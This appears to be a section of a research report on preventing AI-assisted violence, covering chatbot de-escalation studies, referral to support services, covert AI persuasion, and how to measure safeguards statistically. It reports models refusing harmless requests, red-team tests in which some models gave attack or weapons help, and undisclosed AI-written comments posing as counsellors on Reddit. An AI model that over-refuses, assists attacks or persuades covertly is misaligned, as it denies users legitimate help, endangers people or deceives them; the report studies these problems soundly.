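ISD recommends messages that come from people with standing in the community and use its jokes and style, even to the point of "out-meming" it. Fans would understandably rather listen to another fan than to a ministry. But people gain standing in the TCC by making the best edits and knowing the most about killers, so a programme that relies on its most prominent members would reward the behaviour it is meant to discourage. Former fans who can explain why they left seem a safer choice, though they may be hard to find and will need protection from harassment.

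A second proposal is to train the volunteers who run fan communities. They already remove people, they know the codes, and members trust them more than they trust a company's moderators. A moderator might notice that a regular has stopped posting drawings and started asking about dates, and could write to that person privately. But many TCC fans are children, and some of the moderators probably are too. A child shouldn't have to judge whether another child is going to kill someone. Platforms that train these moderators would have to tell them clearly that the decision isn't theirs and give them a quick way to hand the case to a trained adult. The idea doesn't work for 764, where the people who run the chats are often the abusers.

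Sivignon wants families, teachers and other professionals to learn warning signs such as an obsession with gore or with mass killers. He also argues for what public health workers call protective factors, such as friends, a purpose and something to do offline. People can act on both recommendations without settling what the young person believes. The recommendations also fit the leakage studies, which found that the people who hear about a plan are often friends and family.

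For 764, practical help probably matters more than any message. A teenager can't simply leave when members are blackmailing them with intimate pictures. Sivignon writes that exit programmes have to take this coercion and trauma into account. In the United States, a law now requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown asks for it. A support worker who can get the pictures taken down gives the teenager a real chance to stop obeying.

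### The chatbot that de-escalated

Dukić and colleagues tested chatbots in long conversations about hateful beliefs and recorded the kinds of replies they gave. The most common kind refuted the harmful idea and added detailed guidance or sources of help. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT each replied this way more than 70 percent of the time.

The researchers nevertheless single out Claude as the only model that consistently de-escalated. Its average risk score was 1.1 on the 1-to-5 scale and didn't rise over ten prompts. In one exchange, it described where the user's questions were heading, suggested constructive alternatives, and raised the possibility of a difficult conversation with someone the user trusted.

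This is encouraging, but it describes Claude's replies and not their effect. The users were analysts playing a part, so the test could not show anyone's views becoming less extreme. The score also had little room to fall, because Claude was already near the minimum. The finding that Claude de-escalated therefore rests mainly on how the analysts read its replies. A trial that measured users' attitudes before and after, as the conspiracy trials did, would show whether such replies calm anyone.

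The other results suggest where chatbots need work. The nine mainstream systems combined a refutation with detailed guidance or help in 45 percent of replies to the curious user, but in only 36 percent of replies to the one who wanted to act. Shorter refutations partly made up for the difference, but the user closest to acting was still the least likely to get detailed help. Companion chatbots gave these fuller replies only 3 percent of the time, even though lonely people are among their main customers.

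Some systems often changed the subject instead. When an analyst accused Jews who stayed silent about Gaza of complicity in crimes, Replika thanked him for a pair of jeans. Such evasions scored worse than refutations, partly because the scale reserves its best score for replies that are neutral and factual or that discourage harm. Even apart from the scoring, a user who gets an irrelevant reply learns only that this chatbot is useless for the topic, and may turn to another.

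Dukić and colleagues want the British government to fund small trials in which a chatbot supports prevention workers, for instance by calming a first conversation or sorting requests for help, while people make the decisions. This division of labour makes sense because a chatbot can respond at any hour and for as long as someone wants to talk, but it can't visit a family or find out whether there is a gun in the house.

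### How companies pass users on to people

Search engines and social media companies have long shown helplines to people who search for terms linked to self-harm or eating disorders. Since 2019 Facebook has also pointed Americans who search for white supremacist terms to Life After Hate, a group founded by former extremists.

Chatbots can respond to a whole conversation instead of a search term. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with Claude and brings up a banner with local helplines. A similar system for violence would need the same steps:

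1. A classifier or the model itself notices that the user may need help.
2. The chatbot explains what kind of help exists and offers a contact.
3. The user decides whether to get in touch.
4. A trained person takes over, and refers the user to longer-term support if necessary.

People drop out at every step, most of them probably at the third. A chatbot could reduce this loss by helping the user write the first message, or by opening a chat with a counsellor if the user agrees. Companies seldom learn what happens after that because a good support service keeps its conversations confidential, but the service could tell them how many people arrived and how many stayed in contact.

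The services themselves also have a gap. ISD lists organizations in the United States and Britain to which platforms could refer members of nihilistic networks. These cover child exploitation, intimate images, cybercrime, self-harm, eating disorders and psychological distress, but no category is for people who are afraid they might harm others. A general crisis line will usually talk to them, but its volunteers may have little training for a caller who idolizes school shooters, and groups such as Life After Hate mainly have experience with people leaving an ideological movement. Funding a specialized service might do more good than another video campaign.

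There is little evidence that such support prevents violence. *Non criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural radicalisation* (2025), a review of programmes for children and adolescents, found 29 relevant studies, but only one provided evidence about effectiveness. That study, from 2019, measured what people did and found that at-risk young people who received individual support at home as well as taking part in a group were less likely to join a violent extremist group than those who only took part in the group. The difference was statistically significant, but the young people were not assigned at random, so the families who accepted home visits may have been better placed to begin with.

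Referral to support could also be a step between a ban and a call to the police. Dukić and colleagues argue that OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter gave her no help that might have changed her mind, and that companies need a way to refer users whose behavior falls short of an imminent threat. She might well have ignored an offer of help, but making one would have required little of OpenAI, and the company wouldn't have had to be certain that she was dangerous.

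### Persuading people without telling them

Chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and a government or company could use them to change opinions it has no right to influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares eight persuasion strategies across many models and political issues. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Anyone who uses a chatbot against propaganda should therefore check its claims, because a user who spotted even one invented statistic would take it as confirming his suspicions about the authorities.

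Secrecy adds to the danger. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted over a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. When the experiment became public in 2025, the moderators complained, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. If a police force did the same in an extremist forum and was exposed, extremists would use it as propaganda for years, and members would suspect every newcomer who disagreed with them of being a machine.

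The evidence so far suggests that counter-messaging can be open about its purpose and still persuade people. In the conspiracy trials, telling participants that the chatbot wanted to change their minds made no clear difference, though the true loss of persuasive effect could be as large as six points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, finds that a general warning before the conversation makes people harder to persuade. Disclosure is worthwhile even if it makes the messages less persuasive, because people who later discover that they were deceived have good reason to distrust the next offer of help as well.

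The limits on content matter as much as disclosure. A chatbot can reasonably correct false claims, argue against violence and suggest someone to talk to. It should not try to reduce support for lower immigration or for a fringe party, even if extremists want the same thing. The distinction won't always be clear, so companies should publish the instructions they give their models for these conversations and let outsiders test the models.

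### False alarms and lost trust

An unnecessary offer of help does far less damage than an unnecessary police report. In the earlier base-rate example, the filter wrongly flagged 1.2 million people, and showing them all a short notice would mainly annoy them. If one in a hundred then contacted a helpline, its staff would have 12,000 conversations, hardly any with people planning an attack. Many callers might need help for some other reason, but so many calls would overwhelm a small service for potential attackers. It would need more staff, or a first conversation that sends most callers elsewhere.

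The wording of the notice can reduce the harm further. If it mentions extremism, a novelist or a Muslim teenager will think the company takes them for a terrorist. Offering someone to talk to about anger or violent thoughts avoids that accusation, and a person who really is close to violence may also find the offer easier to accept.

Support referrals are hardest to reconcile with police referrals. People will confide in a support service only if they believe it won't report them for a dark thought, yet it can't stay silent about a credible plan to kill someone. Therapists have handled this for decades by telling patients at the start what they must report. AI companies should do the same before they connect a user to a counsellor, and should keep the counsellor's notes away from the staff who decide on bans and police reports unless there is a serious threat. Some users will leave when they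 read the conditions. If a company hid the conditions and users found out after an arrest, many more would leave, including some who had been about to ask for help.

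## Measuring whether an intervention worked

The most direct way to test any of these interventions is to count attacks before and after it. This can work when an organization attacks often. For example, according to van Dongen's *The science of fighting terrorism*, the criminologist Gary LaFree judged British measures against the Provisional IRA by the number of attacks that followed. But AI-assisted plots are so rare that this method would usually take years to produce a result.

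### Why counting attacks rarely settles the matter

ICCT counted eleven plots in about 22 months, or about six a year. If a company introduced a new safeguard and the next year brought only four plots, the drop would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Even if it did nothing, a year with four or fewer plots would occur about 29 percent of the time. The 29 percent comes from the Poisson distribution, which assumes that plots happen independently and at a steady average rate. The count would have to fall to one or zero before a drop at least that large had less than a 5 percent chance of happening with an ineffective safeguard. If the safeguard halved the rate to three a year, a year with one plot or none would still occur only about one time in five.

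With more years of data, smaller effects become visible. If *a* is the yearly rate before the change and *b* the rate after it, the number of years needed is approximately:

n = (1.645√a + 0.842√b)² / (a − b)²

In a one-sided test, the 1.645 limits the risk of mistaking chance for success to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall.

| Yearly number before | Yearly number after | Years needed |
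|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 45 | 33.75 | 2 |
| 45 | 43.5 | 122 |

The last two rows start from the 45 attacks that EU countries reported for 2025. A fall of a quarter in this total would show up in two years instead of 15, but a chatbot safeguard would cause a much smaller fall because it affects only the plots in which someone uses a chatbot. If all six AI-assisted plots had been among the 45 and the safeguard had prevented a quarter of them, the total would have fallen only to 43.5.

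The formula underestimates the time needed because it assumes the earlier rate is known. Eleven plots in 22 months are consistent with a true average of about three to 11 a year. If researchers had to estimate the earlier rate too, they would need about 29 years of data before the change and 29 after it to detect a fall from 6 to 4.5 plots a year.

The formula also assumes that the rate would have stayed the same without the intervention. The European Commission's count of terrorist incidents fell from 120 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use* (2026). A drop that large would almost never happen by chance if the underlying rate had stayed at 120, so either the violence or the way countries reported it must have changed. A programme launched in January 2024 would therefore have appeared to halve the number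 of incidents even if it had no effect.

### What else moves the count

Better reporting can hide an intervention's success. If 12 AI-assisted plots take place each year and half become public, the count is six. If an intervention then prevents three of the 12, but police get better at searching suspects' chats so that two-thirds of the remaining nine become public, the count is still six. Wider use of chatbots can also hide a success.

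Timing is another difficulty. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, so the first cases to become public after a change may involve the old version of a chatbot. Companies also tend to tighten their rules after a terrible attack or an unusually bad year. The following year will probably be better even if the new rules do nothing, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more typical one.

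One attack doesn't prove that a measure failed, either. A book chapter published by Brookings (2016) argues that the US government treated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the start of a trend, although attacks on that scale are extremely rare, and later found the changes it made in response hard to undo. A legislator who rewrites the rules after each school shooting may make the same mistake.

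### How the usual figures mislead

Attacks are too rare to show whether an intervention worked, so most companies and governments report something that happens more often. The traditional measures assume an organization. For example, CNA (2015), an American defence research centre, suggests counting captured or killed members by rank, along with splits, infighting and changes of leadership. But the TCC has no ranks, and in 764 a change of leader may increase abuse.

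Companies count bans, removed posts and police referrals, but these counts measure the companies' own work. They can rise because a company has become better at finding misuse or because there is more misuse to find. They can also rise because one person opened ten accounts in a row and had each one banned, or because the company lowered its threshold for referrals, which doesn't necessarily identify more planners. Police figures have the same weakness. Cook reports that in June and July 2026, investigators from nine European countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to The Com. To tell whether this weakened the network, we would need to know how many people used those addresses and how quickly members opened new ones.

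Refusal rates describe what a user gets, but a high rate may just mean that a model is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7 percent of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11 percent of the harmless requests and complied with only 0.3 percent of the harmful ones.

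Making a model stricter can still lead it to refuse more harmless requests. On some tests of hacking requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Some developers may be better than others at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones, which may explain the missing correlation. But when a single developer lowers a model's threshold for refusing, the model usually answers fewer malicious requests and refuses more harmless ones.

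Clicks are easy to collect but very easy to misread, because an advertising system that maximizes clicks will find people who click often, and they may not be drawn to violence. Attitude surveys come closer to measuring an intervention's effect, but participants may guess which answer the organizers want, and radical attitudes seldom lead to violence.

### Five measures that are more useful

The measures below are better guides because each describes something that happened to users or testers, and because a company would find it harder to improve them just by doing more of the same work. However, none of them counts prevented attacks.

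| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the help testers get | Number of answers at each grade of harm | Developers may train models on the test questions |
| Time to return after a ban | Days until the user is back, and the share still away | The company misses people it doesn't recognize |
| Reach to new users | People who see or join a network for the first time | A banned user with a new name looks like a newcomer |
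| Referrals confirmed by police | Share in which police found a plan, weapons or other evidence of intent | It rises if the company reports only obvious cases |
| Displacement | Gains on other services compared with the loss on the first | Private chats and small sites stay out of sight |

Tech Against Terrorism now fails a model that scores below 90 out of 100 or gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). The second condition accounts for severity by failing a model that is careful on average but occasionally gives a disastrous answer. In the organization's earlier pilot, 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what the public can find. Nine of those models gave accurate instructions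 that someone could act on. These two counts are more useful to a regulator than the pilot's overall refusal rate of 57 percent.

If a single complete dangerous answer counts as failure, a model is more likely to fail a test with more questions. A model that gives such an answer to one question in 500 has an 18 percent chance of failing a test of 100 questions and a 63 percent chance of failing a test of 500. Testers who compare models, or two versions of the same model, should therefore keep the number of questions the same.

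The average time to return can mislead when it leaves out people who don't come back. If a company bans ten people and two return the next day, the average among those two is one day, which makes the ban look like a complete failure even though eight people stayed away. It is clearer to report what share had returned after a day, a month and a year.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured newcomers by counting usernames that had never appeared in a community before. They first collected the community's entire available history, because otherwise every regular would have looked new at the start of the study. Their method can't distinguish a real newcomer from an old member with a new name. A platform that can recognize devices could separate the two, at least roughly.

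When a company measures how often its referrals to the police were right, the cases it never hears back about matter as much as the confirmed ones. Suppose it makes 200 referrals, hears back about 50 and learns that 30 of those were right. It could advertise a success rate of 60 percent, but the true rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 15 percent, if none of the other 150 were right, to 90 percent, if all of them were. The company should publish all three figures and keep asking the police about the unanswered cases.

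Displacement is the hardest of the five to measure. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could follow only people who kept the same username, about 20 percent of users on r/The_Donald's new site and 13 percent on r/Incels' new site. They chose these communities partly because both had moved to public websites. Following members into scattered private channels, where members of 764 are likely to go, would have raised further technical and ethical problems. Displacement can also change the kind of harm. Public Safety Canada summarizes an earlier review, which found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but may have shifted some terrorism to bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking.

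### How good the existing evaluations are

The same review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and some evidence that a few measures might increase terrorism. Later reviews have found more studies but little more evidence about what works. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* describes a search of nearly 70,000 records for evaluations of policing, courts and prisons, which found 67 eligible studies, 14 of them randomized trials. Very few measured whether an intervention reduced violent extremism or radicalization, and none took place in sub-Saharan Africa, where Boko Haram operates.

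*Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness for reducing violent extremism* (Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues, 2020) found 2,273 potentially relevant studies, but only one was rigorous enough to include. That study, of a Muslim-led community programme in the United States, had a serious risk of bias. Participants reported small to medium improvements on some questions, but people outside the programme did better on one about making friends with people of other races. A second review, of partnerships between police and other agencies, found the same study and no others on radicalization.

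Some reviewers are more positive. *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs* associates success with a sense of belonging, trust, religious mentoring and critical thinking, but notes that the field has no generally accepted metrics. If one programme counts good attendance as success and another counts changed attitudes, it is hard to know what the successful ones have in common.

Many of these programmes may work, but often nobody can tell, because nobody recorded what participants were like beforehand or found a comparable group. *Improving the Evaluation of Interventions* (Glazzard and Jones, 2020), a study for the European Commission's counter-terrorism work abroad, therefore advises funders to design the evaluation at the start of a programme, when it costs little, because it may be impossible later.

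### Designs that can show cause and effect

Randomized trials give the strongest evidence. Braddock (2019), in *A Brief Primer on Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Methods*, lists the low base rate of terrorism among the perceived barriers to experiments. A trial can avoid this problem by measuring a more common outcome. Suppose a chatbot offers a support service to users who write about violent thoughts, and 1 percent of them contact it. To test whether new wording raises this to 1.5 percent, a company would need about 6,100 users in each group, with the same error limits as in the calculation of plots. A large company could have a result within days, but it would only show whether the wording affected contact with the service.

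Randomization is defensible where nobody knows which option is better, such as two wordings or two lengths of suspension, but no company should randomize whether it reports a credible murder plan. Friends also influence each other, which can blur the difference between the groups in a trial. If half the members of a chat server see fewer videos of killers, the other half may send them the links. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole servers to one group or the other, but they then need many servers, because a trial with two servers of 5,000 people each is closer to a trial with two participants than to one with 10,000.

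A staggered rollout suits changes that everyone will eventually get. Tumblr could stop recommending TCC blogs in five randomly chosen countries, add five more two months later, and compare countries that have the change with those still waiting. A notorious attack during the rollout would affect both groups. The order has to be random because if Tumblr started with the countries where the problem had just peaked, their numbers would probably fall even without the change. OpenAI had a similar opportunity, whether or not it used it, when it introduced new limits on violent conversations in late 2026. Rijo reports that OpenAI said in October that the limits would start rolling out within weeks, but outsiders can use the rollout only if they know who got which change and when.

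To measure the effect of a ban, researchers often have to settle for a matched comparison. They look for a community of similar size, growth and tone that the platform left alone, and follow both. This comparison can mislead because platforms ban communities for a reason. The banned community may have been getting worse in ways the data don't capture, or its moderators may already have built another site.

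Independent researchers can test chatbots covertly, without the company's cooperation and without giving it a chance to prepare. The CCDH and CNN posed as teenagers in the United States and Ireland, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Testing in two countries could also help evaluate a law that applies in only one of them. If serious help fell from 40 to 20 percent of the Irish tests after a new EU rule, and from 40 to 35 percent of the American tests, the best estimate of the rule's effect would be a reduction of 15 points (20 − 5). This method fails if the company applies the rule worldwide, because the American tests would no longer be a comparison group.

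### What companies and authorities would have to publish

Outsiders can't use most of these designs with the figures that companies now release. They would need at least:

- the date of each change to a safeguard, and which users it affected
- the number of users flagged, reviewed, banned, offered help and referred to the police, by quarter and country
- the outcome of each referral, including those the police never answered
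- for each known attacker with an account, whether the company noticed anything and what it did

OpenAI's promised safety report could include all of this, but the company has left itself free to decide which findings are meaningful. Police would have to help with the third item, for instance by reporting on a short form whether they found evidence of a plan. Governments also need a common definition of nihilistic violence to compile statistics on it. Europol doesn't count it, partly because definitions differ and partly because some of the acts are ordinary crimes.

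European law will soon force some companies to disclose more. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. From January 2027 they must submit to yearly audits, publish moderation reports twice a year and open internal data to vetted researchers (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The companies choose their own auditors, so the researchers' access may be the more valuable check. The Commission expects researchers to help assess the "adequacy, efficiency and impact" of companies' measures against serious risks, which is close to judging whether an intervention worked.

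It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The Commission listed it as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ordinary chats don't necessarily involve a search. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a system related to the search engine. This matters for preventing violence because someone could discuss an attack for months without ChatGPT ever searching the web.

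Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, or go through vetting to see internal data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Public posts may be enough to count newcomers, but a study of returning users needs internal records. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organizational barriers still hindered this kind of research. The Act's strictest tier covers only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it leaves out the small sites where banned communities tend to regroup.

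Some of these records are sensitive. A table of 200 referrals by country and type of threat could identify a single farmer in a small region, and flagged chats may contain confessions from people who never meant any harm. Companies can combine small categories before publishing, and let researchers analyse the chats on a secure system that lets them export only totals. Safety test results can likewise be published by severity, while the questions and dangerous answers stay private.
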